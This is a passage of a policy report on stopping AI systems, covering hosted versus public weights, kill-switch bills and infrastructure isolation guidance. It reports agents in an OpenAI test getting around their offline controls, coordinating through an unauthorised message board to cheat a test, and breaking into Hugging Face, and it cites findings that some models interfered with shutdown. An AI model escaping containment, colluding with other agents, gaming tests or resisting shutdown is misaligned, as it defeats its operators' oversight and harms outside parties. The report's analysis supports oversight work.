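The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and the company agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In August, a group of senators warned that unpredictable decisions about access could do wider harm even when the security concern was real. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) lists operators of critical infrastructure among those who need to know whether they will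 have access.

### Hosted models and public weights

Anthropic could stop Fable 5 everywhere because its customers never had a copy. To run a model, a computer needs its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Users send questions to those servers and receive only the answers.

The developer withdraws the model by setting its servers to reject requests for it and asking any resellers to do the same. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

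A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone with suitable computers can download the file, copy it and run it without contacting the developer. Deleting the original later prevents new downloads only from that site. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people had downloaded a model and the authorities managed to delete 99.9% of the copies, ten would remain, and any of their owners could put the file back online.

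Governments could still make a large public model harder to use. It may need expensive chips, and governments could press cloud companies to refuse to run it. But they would have to persuade many companies in many countries, and some users would have their own chips.

Public weights also reduce the benefit of withdrawing a hosted model. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic found could match Fable 5's results, comes from a Chinese family whose developer publishes the weights. An American export order could not have removed Kimi K2.7 from computers that already had it. Theft of a hosted model's weights would create the same problem.

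Withdrawing a model may not stop an agent either, as Nguyen warned. Notion's agents kept running on Opus 4.8, and a harness running a harmful agent could switch models in the same way. To stop such an agent, people also have to stop the harness or get every company whose models it might use to refuse its requests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents based on several models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their task did not include attacking Hugging Face. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the incident.

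OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat in the test, according to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026). The attack grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

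| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack first appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 7 July | The period that METR and Redwood examined begins |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

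OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and seven days after it ended. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. At that average rate, stopping the agents after an hour would have limited them to about 300 actions.

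The delay was longer still if counted from the first sign of trouble. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, says OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. Ireland's HSE had a similar problem with its antivirus alerts. The signs at OpenAI may have been harder to recognise because staff expect to see attacks when they are testing a model's ability to attack.

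Hugging Face cut off access before OpenAI asked it to. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI, reports that the company finished its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give access to an account. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. This could protect only Hugging Face's own systems, and the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

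Most of the evidence about the delay comes from OpenAI itself. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes May, when the behaviour first appeared, and the week after the attack, when OpenAI was tracing the source. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report therefore provides good independent evidence of what the agents did, but much less evidence of why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

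This was at least close to a loss of control by the definition given earlier. OpenAI did not intend the attack, and it could not direct agents whose actions it did not know about. The agents depended on its computers, so it could probably have halted them quickly at any time, but like Wiener's factory owner, it did not know that it was time to do so. Anthropic did not have this problem in June because the government told it when to act.

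### Four ways to stop an agent

An operator can revoke an agent's credentials, cut its network access, stop its computation or cut the power to its servers. The later measures stop more but also do more harm to other users.

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Use of the accounts and keys the operator knows about | The agent itself, and any access it has stolen |
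| Cutting network access | Contact with outside systems | The agent's work on the machines it can still reach |
| Stopping computation | The agent's programs and model on those servers | Copies elsewhere, and programs it has left on other machines |
| Cutting power | Everything on the affected servers | Copies elsewhere |

Revoking credentials is quick and barely affects anyone else. The operator can also give an agent keys that expire after 15 minutes unless someone renews them. However, an operator cannot revoke a stolen key it does not know about. In OpenAI's case, somebody would have had to find the affected accounts on at least five platforms.

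An operator cutting an agent's network access should use equipment the agent cannot alter. OpenAI's agents had got around the controls meant to keep them offline, so changing another setting in the same software might not have helped. The operator also has to cut internal connections. OpenAI had put its agents in separate *sandboxes*, enclosed environments for running untrusted programs, but the agents still exchanged messages.

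The most effective way to stop a large group of agents is often to switch off the servers that run their model. Each agent needs the model's output to choose its next step, so this can halt 1,200 agents at once. Many data centres run software that automatically restarts failed programs, and the operator must disable that too. Saving the logs before the shutdown helps investigators. At the Polish heat plant, investigators lost useful evidence when staff reset the controllers.

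To stop computation at many companies, a government would first have to find the computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses tracking AI chips and monitoring their use as preparations for a coordinated halt. These preparations would take far longer than the halt.

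Cutting power is the crudest measure. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails, so staff would have to switch those off as well. Other customers' programs would stop too, perhaps including a hospital's patient records system.

Palisade Research found in 2025 that, in tests, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. This is another reason to keep the controls out of an agent's reach.

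OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's planned changes under security and containment, monitoring, alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and incident response. Better monitoring would have mattered most in July, because none of the four measures helps until a person or a program triggers it.

An automatic stop could save the days people spend working out what is happening, but it will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose pausing a test costs $10,000 in lost research, a break-in would cost $5 million, and a pause has a 90% chance of preventing it (invented figures). By the decision rule, the pause is worthwhile once the chance of a break-in exceeds $10,000 / (0.9 × $5 million), or about 0.2%. The operator could tolerate roughly 450 pauses for every real attack. An agent that schedules operations in a hospital would need a much higher threshold,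 because each pause could delay treatment.

### How much critical services rely on AI

It is easier to find out how many organisations use AI than how many depend on it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a US health department brief, reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. These programs estimate, for example, which patients are likely to get worse. A hospital that lost such a program would usually still have its doctors, nurses and test results, so it might stay open but provide worse care.

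That figure is two years old, and it covers a type of AI that does not necessarily rely on a hosted model like Fable 5. There seem to be no comparable figures for how much power, water and transport operators depend on AI in 2026. The approved list for Mythos 5 included organisations that run critical infrastructure, but its purpose was to find security flaws, and a water company can keep pumping without it. Waymo's taxis depend completely on AI, but their driving software runs on computers in the cars, so withdrawing a hosted chatbot would not stop them.

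Dependence on AI models is likely to grow. Anthropic has announced partnerships with two technology services companies. TCS will build products using Claude for clients in health care and the public sector, among others, and DXC will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Some of those clients' customers may not know which model they are using. If that model stopped, they could lose a service because of a supplier's problem, as London hospitals did when ransomware hit Synnovis.

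Even a modest use of AI can become hard to give up. Suppose 200 doctors at a hospital each save half an hour a day because an AI program drafts their notes (invented figures). If the program stopped, the doctors would have 100 more hours of work a day between them, or more than 12 eight-hour shifts. They could probably manage for a week by working late. But if the hospital had used the time saved to employ fewer doctors, it might have to cancel appointments on the first day.

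The risks are greater when AI is connected to operational technology. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several foreign counterparts published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators not to let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions. They say people should remain responsible for safety, and equipment should keep running safely or stop safely if the AI fails. They also suggest sending data out of the control system for analysis without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

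This advice still allows many uses of AI that an operator could stop with little disruption. If a program predicts when pumps will break, the company can disconnect it and go back to regular inspections. To disconnect a program that adjusts the pumps itself, the company needs an ordinary controller that can take over and staff who know the right settings.

Human approval is also useful only if the operator has enough time to check each recommendation. A hypothetical operator who receives 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has at most 96 seconds for each. That may be enough to compare a number with a gauge, but not to call a colleague at the pump. The company could let the program make trivial adjustments within fixed limits without approval, so that the operator has time to check the few recommendations that could cause harm.

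## Laws on who may order a shutdown

The US government used export law to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it had no law written for stopping an AI model. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

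Congress had passed no law of this kind by early October, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Which companies and models the House bill covers

The bill applies to a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

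The revenue test may exempt even the biggest developer's newest model in its first calendar year. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. This gap exists only if the test counts each model's revenue separately, rather than adding up the revenue from all of a company's large systems. The Secretary could settle this, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of its becoming law and every year afterwards.

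Companies would have to be able to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The developer of a hosted model can probably do all of this already, since Anthropic cut off every user within hours in June. The bill would make it a legal duty, but wouldn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown or prove in advance that it works.

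### Incidents that would allow an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of these would be enough:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
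- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is broader than the definition of loss of control given earlier, because it applies even if the operator can still stop the system. The Secretary could therefore issue an order before anyone was harmed, for example if an agent gained unauthorised access to its own weights.

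The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July. But the bill's emergency power might not have applied to either. In June, researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but no one had died and the model had not pursued a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the bill excludes incidents that happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". This exclusion could matter a great deal because developers often see dangerous behaviour first in tests.

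Even if the power had applied in July, an order would probably have come too late to stop the attack, because OpenAI did not trace it to its agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. The Secretary could have acted on other information, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. An order in late July could have prevented only further attacks.

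Companies might have to respond sooner than that. The Secretary must consider requiring graduated responses when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down or disable one of its abilities before shutting it down. But the Secretary could decide not to require this, and the emergency clause does not allow a government order based on risk alone.

### The order and the appeal

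The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither has to agree. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, for instance by inspecting the site.

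| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | Last chance for the company to ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| Five days after that request | The Secretary decides, and no answer counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | Last chance for the company to ask a federal appeals court to review it |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not pause the order. This makes sense in an emergency, because a dangerous system could do a lot of harm in a week. It also means a mistaken order could stay in force for a week before the Secretary has to answer the company.

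A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the penalty might cost it less than switching off its main product. But the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and managers would find a court order harder to ignore.

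The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model, which is a common weakness. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully set out when it could run again. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. It rarely gives enough detail to settle who may press the button or what a safe state is.

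### A hospital network that relies on the model

The House bill deals with dependence mainly when officials write the rules. They must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. They must also consider whether to require companies to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version, though they do not have to require it.

The emergency clause is even weaker. It requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which covers the danger from the AI system but leaves out the harm from the shutdown and the restart (*C* in the decision rule given earlier).

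In this invented example, a network of 12 hospitals has 3,000 inpatients. Its records software uses a covered model to summarise each patient's notes at the two daily shift changes, saving a nurse six minutes per summary. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the Secretary orders the model's developer to shut it down, because the same model, working as an agent for a bank, has altered its own safety restrictions.

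The developer notifies its customers, including the company that makes the records software, which then has to tell the hospitals. The night nurses may first hear of the order when the summaries stop appearing. They can still read the full notes, but this takes 600 extra hours of work a day across the network, or 50 twelve-hour shifts. If the developer asks for reconsideration on Sunday evening and the Secretary reverses the order the following Friday, the hospitals will have needed about 4,200 extra hours. Nurses who don't have the time will read less of the notes, and some will miss information in them.

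The Secretary could have avoided most of this by suspending only the agents that can act on other computers, since the bill allows an order aimed at particular patterns of use. But the Secretary would have had to know on Friday evening that hospitals relied on the model for other work. The bill doesn't require anyone to keep a list of critical users or test a substitute for them. It also lets only the AI company ask for reconsideration or court review, so the hospitals would have to sue under some other law, as Legion did over the June order.

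The opposite problem arises if the model itself endangers patients in the hospital. Suppose a fault makes it recommend wrong doses, and one patient dies every second day. A miscalculation probably does not count as pursuing an unintended goal, so the Secretary might have to wait for the tenth death, on day 19. The hospitals would not need the government's permission to stop using the model, and could do so after the first death if someone worked out its cause.

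### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a different arrangement in his AI Emergency Button Act. It would require companies selling advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch but let them decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Leaving the decision to companies makes political misuse less likely, and the developer often knows most about its model. But it relies on the party that loses most from a shutdown to order one, which is the problem Vermeer raised about operators' incentives.

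On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 15 September that there was no timetable for a vote.

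Paul's objection is a good one against a broad law. People can usually just turn off software that checks prescriptions, and a compulsory emergency mechanism would add cost and perhaps another way for the software to fail. The objection is weaker against a law limited to a few very large models, though a prescription program may run on one of them.

### California's order and recommendations

California has moved faster than Congress, but it has no shutdown law either. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September. It asked state officials and outside experts to report by 16 November on whether the state should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, and whether one would be feasible and effective, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Many reports described the order as a move towards a kill switch,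 but it did not impose one. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers from technology and academia. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

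The resulting report recommends that the state be able to order a shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

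This design improves on the House bill's by letting officials act on a threat without waiting for an incident and by requiring the order to end. The least restrictive measure would often do users the least harm, though that is not guaranteed. Suspending one hospital's account, for example, would restrict the developer only slightly but would severely affect the hospital.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two further recommendations that would help. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their large systems, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to notify California by 22 July, still nine days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

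The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, but Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

### Shutting down data centres

A proposed UK amendment deals with shutting down data centres rather than particular models. This power could stop a model running in a data centre even if its developer had published the weights, but officials would need to know what else was running there. A British order could not compel a data centre in Virginia or Singapore to shut down, even if British hospitals were using a dangerous model there. The amendment would therefore work best against a system already traced to a particular British site.

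Perez also recommends emergency powers over infrastructure providers, but treats infrastructure as one of several places where an agent could be stopped. A government could use these powers if the developer refused to act or no longer controlled the model.

### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

In June 2010, US senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and require the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, to take protective measures. Opponents called this an "internet kill switch". The sponsors rejected the name, though Lieberman had encouraged it by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed to be able to do the same.

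The 2010 bill's sponsors argued that it was narrower than a power the president already had. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, and radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. The bill required the least disruptive measures feasible, and an emergency declaration would expire after 30 days unless the president extended it. A Senate committee amended the bill to require Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days.

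The full Senate never voted on the bill. In February 2011, weeks after Egypt's government disconnected the country's internet providers, the sponsors introduced a new version stating that no federal official could shut down the internet, but it also failed.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for a shutdown | Limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Proportionate to the incident, with no end date | Introduced in July 2026, not law by October |
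| AI Emergency Button Act | The AI company | The company's judgement | Not a government order | Blocked from fast passage in September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control | Least restrictive measure, ends with the danger | Awaiting legislation after November 2026 |
| 2010 cybersecurity bill | The president | A declared cyber emergency | Least disruptive measures, 30 days at a time | Lapsed |

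The 2010 bill gave people who depended on a network more protection than the House's AI bill would give a model's users, even though critics attacked the 2010 bill as a threat to liberty.

Section 706 is still in force, but it is a poor tool for stopping an AI model. Congress wrote it for telephone exchanges and radio stations, and how far it applies to the internet is uncertain. Even if a president could use it to cut a data centre's connections, the model would keep running inside. The Department of Homeland Security also has a procedure for shutting down mobile phone service in an area, for example to prevent someone from setting off a bomb by phone. Before a shutdown, officials ask a series of questions to check that it is necessary. A similar check would have helped in the hospital example if it had included asking who would lose service.

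### How often legal authority was missing

All these proposals assume that someone needs more authority to stop dangerous systems. Perez tested this assumption using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

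In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and a court could easily have stopped using it, but nobody had a process for withdrawing it.

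| Type of case | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 cases | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agents and other autonomous systems | 5 | 30 |

The last two rows overlap and show the opposite pattern from the total. When a system physically hurt people or acted largely on its own, people usually lacked a technical means of stopping it. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. Even a regulator with full authority could not have intervened in the seconds available.

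The figure of 506 is uncertain. Perez classified most deepfakes and other false content spread through online platforms as legal gaps, on the grounds that the law gave nobody a clear duty to remove them. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would classify many of these cases as technical gaps instead. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, and there is no measure of how often they agreed on the finer choice between law and technology. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. The database also records mainly failures, because a system that someone stops before it does harm rarely makes the news.

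The total only weakly supports the House bill in any case. Most of the 506 cases involved harms such as deepfakes, fraud or biased decisions, and an emergency order to shut down a $100 million model would be the wrong remedy for many of them. The 35 cases involving autonomous systems are closer to what the bill's sponsors fear. The technology to stop the system was missing in 30 of them, which suggests that the duty to build and maintain it may matter more than the government's power to order its use. But 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, too few to say much about systems like those that attacked Hugging Face.

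### Misuse, attackers and models nobody can recall

Critics of government shutdown powers fear that officials will use them against companies or speech they dislike, as Iran's government did with its national gateway. The House bill requires a report to Congress after each order and allows court review, but the official who issues the order also decides the first appeal. Supporters can reply that the government already stops models without such safeguards. Lieu's office complained that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Anthropic objected to the June order but, as Perez notes, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent legal process. But the House bill does not restrict this use of export law, so officials could still choose the route with fewer safeguards.

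A compulsory kill switch could also attract attackers. Someone who broke into the mechanism, or forged a government order, could cut off every hospital and bank using a model. This risk already exists because any company that hosts a model can switch it off. The House bill leaves the controls with the company and does not give the government a remote switch, which is safer than a single mechanism for the whole industry. Companies could reduce the risk further by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and checking each order through a separate channel.

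Supporters respond to concerns about harm to users by arguing that reliable controls will help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backs the bill, said that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. That may be true of a hospital choosing between two suppliers, but the hospital would also want to know how often the government might order a shutdown and what would replace the model, neither of which the bill specifies. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Many of them would probably still be angry if their own hospital lost a system it needed.

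The bill can do least about models with public weights, because no order could recall the copies. The main definition also excludes developers that publish a model without hosting it. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available, and could perhaps bring in large cloud companies that host such models. Supporters can fairly say that a law covering the most powerful hosted models is still worth having, because not every dangerous system will be available for anyone to download. But customers who fear a sudden government shutdown may choose models they can run on their own computers, and if many do, a future order will reach fewer of the systems in use.

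## The CI Fortify plan for three months of isolation

The shutdown laws that legislators proposed in 2026 would do little to help people manage without a system that an official has switched off. CI Fortify is government guidance on that kind of preparation for critical infrastructure (CI). Under it, operators of power, water and similar services should be able to disconnect their vital systems from every other network and keep critical services running for three months.

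The agencies behind CI Fortify were mainly concerned with foreign governments and criminals. They describe AI as making those attackers more capable, for example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, but do not discuss an AI system acting against its operator's wishes. Operators do not have to follow the advice.

### From Australia to its allies

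The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, published the original *CI Fortify* in October 2025. It asked operators to develop the ability to isolate vital OT and the systems that support it for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly and completely. A service counts as critical if Australians need it to survive, or if national security and economic stability depend on it.

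Operators need to be able to rebuild their systems because isolation may fail or come too late. An intruder may already have planted a program that starts after the connection is cut, or may have tampered with the usual backups. ASD advises operators to keep tested copies of their settings and device software offline, and to store spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly.

Three months is more a planning device than a forecast. Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at ASD, said in iTnews' *ASD to critical infra* that a company could disconnect its OT from its billing system for a week or two without much harm, but not for three months. Planning for that long makes managers work out which systems are essential. It also gives them time to make other arrangements if a crisis lasts six months. The target does not seem excessive, given that Ireland's health service took more than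 four months to recover.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched its own version on 5 May 2026 and asked operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months". Cybersecurity Dive reported that intelligence agencies feared China might sabotage Western infrastructure to keep the United States and its allies out of a conflict over Taiwan. CISA told operators to assume that in such a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections would be unreliable and attackers would already have some access to their OT. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, said in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) that the plan covers what to do when cybersecurity fails.

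On 28 July, a day after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, ASD and CISA published much more detailed advice. ASD had spent 12 months consulting industry, so the advice was not a response to those attacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists the FBI and the British and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies among the other partners. The joint guide, ASD's *CI Fortify* advice for isolating vital systems, asks operators to prepare for "an extended period" of isolation. It doesn't specify a number of months, but Hutchison still described three months as the target. The agencies often write that operators "must" do something, but they explain in a disclaimer that the word refers to best practice, not law.

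### The six steps

The joint guide takes an operator through these steps:

1. Identify the vital systems and networks, meaning the smallest set that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify critical customers, such as military bases and other essential services, and decide how much they must receive, for example in megawatts or millions of gallons of water a day.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how far the operator can trust them.
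4. Map every connection to the vital systems and find the places to cut.
5. Build equipment that makes a clean cut possible at those places.
6. Write an isolation plan, test it and keep a printed copy.

Deciding which systems are vital may be difficult. Hutchison told iTnews that managers may regard a business system as vital even though water would still flow without it. They can also overlook a system that the OT needs because it sits in the office network. Colonial Pipeline, for example, had to restore some of its business systems before it could restart.

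Setting a target for critical customers lets an operator plan for less than its normal service. Suppose a power company normally delivers 2,000 megawatts but its critical customers need only 300 (invented figures). It may be able to supply them through a few substations and concentrate its staff there. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that energy and transport companies can choose which customers to serve when capacity falls, but water companies can't. A water company may have to maintain water pressure across a whole district to supply one hospital.

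The third step puts barriers inside the network to limit how far an intruder can move. Ireland's health service largely lacked these barriers. An operator that puts its most critical controllers in their own zone can also cut off that zone without stopping everything else.

For each connection in the fourth step, the operator records who owns the systems at both ends, what information passes between them, how long the service can run without the connection and whom to call in an emergency. The list should include suppliers' remote access, cloud services, links to other utilities and connections that are easy to forget, such as the mobile data network that attackers used to get into the smaller Polish heat plant.

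### Five stages for an electricity company

The agencies illustrate disconnection in stages with a fictitious company that runs high-voltage transmission lines. Its control-centre staff use central software to read instruments at the substations and send commands to them. The company also exchanges data with neighbouring grid companies and with an independent system operator, which balances supply and demand across a region. The agencies list what to disconnect at each stage, and the last column of the table gives the losses the company would probably face.

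| Stage | What the company disconnects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Repairs from home, so engineers on call have to travel |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from elsewhere on its own premises | Repairs from office desks, so engineers have to work in the control room or at a substation |
| 3 | All links between OT and its other systems | Automatic data for billing, maintenance and planning, which staff have to copy by hand |
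| 4 | Lower-priority links to other companies' OT | Some live readings from neighbouring grids, which staff have to request by telephone |
| 5 | All remaining outside connections | Automatic exchange of data with the system operator and the most important neighbours |

The first two stages cause few problems when systems are working normally, but they can prolong a fault because an engineer has to travel to the site, as happened when Britain's flight-planning computer failed.

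Stage 3 does more damage to the business. The company can still deliver electricity, but it gradually loses track of what it has delivered, which equipment needs maintenance and how much customers owe. Staff can transfer figures on paper for a while, but over three months the company would probably need extra people to do it.

Even in complete isolation, a company that owns the communication lines between its control centre and its substations can open and close breakers remotely, without sending a crew to every substation. Its staff would have to agree power flows with neighbouring companies by telephone or radio, and would see less of any trouble developing on the wider grid.

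A gradual plan lets the company act on weak evidence. Suppose an attack could cause a loss of $500 million and the alert lasts ten days (all figures here are invented). Ending remote access (stage 1) costs $10,000 a day and has a 30% chance of stopping the attack. By the decision rule given earlier, this is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.07%. Complete isolation (stage 5) costs $1 million a day and has a 90% chance of stopping the attack. Moving from stage 1 to stage 5 adds $9.9 million over the ten days and raises the chance of stopping the attack by 60 percentage points, which is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds 3.3%.

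Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". The agencies want operators to decide in advance what will trigger each stage, but they suggest no triggers and do not discuss who should have the authority to order a stage to begin. Unlike Colonial, a company whose plan requires a board meeting before stage 3 might have the right equipment and still act too late.

### Separate equipment and shared equipment

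*Physical separation* means that vital systems share no working equipment with other systems. It makes isolation possible but does not guarantee it. For example, a company still cannot isolate its vital systems if their control software stops whenever it cannot reach a server in the office network.

If a company hasn't separated its control computers from its office computers, there may be no connection it can unplug to isolate the control computers. Many companies connect both groups to the same *switch*, a box that passes data between the machines on a local network. Turning off the switch disconnects both groups.

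Companies often divide a shared switch through its settings instead. A *virtual local area network* (VLAN) is a group of connections that the switch treats as a separate network. VLANs are cheap and work on almost any existing equipment, but they keep the networks apart only while the settings stay unchanged. An intruder who obtains the administrator's password could reconnect the networks in seconds from another country, and a technician could do the same by mistake. If the two networks have separate switches and no link between them, the intruder needs somebody in the building to connect them.

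The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call such settings "minimally effective" and accept them only as a temporary measure. They have similar doubts about software that configures a whole network from one place. This software saves work, but an intruder who takes it over may be able to undo the separation everywhere.

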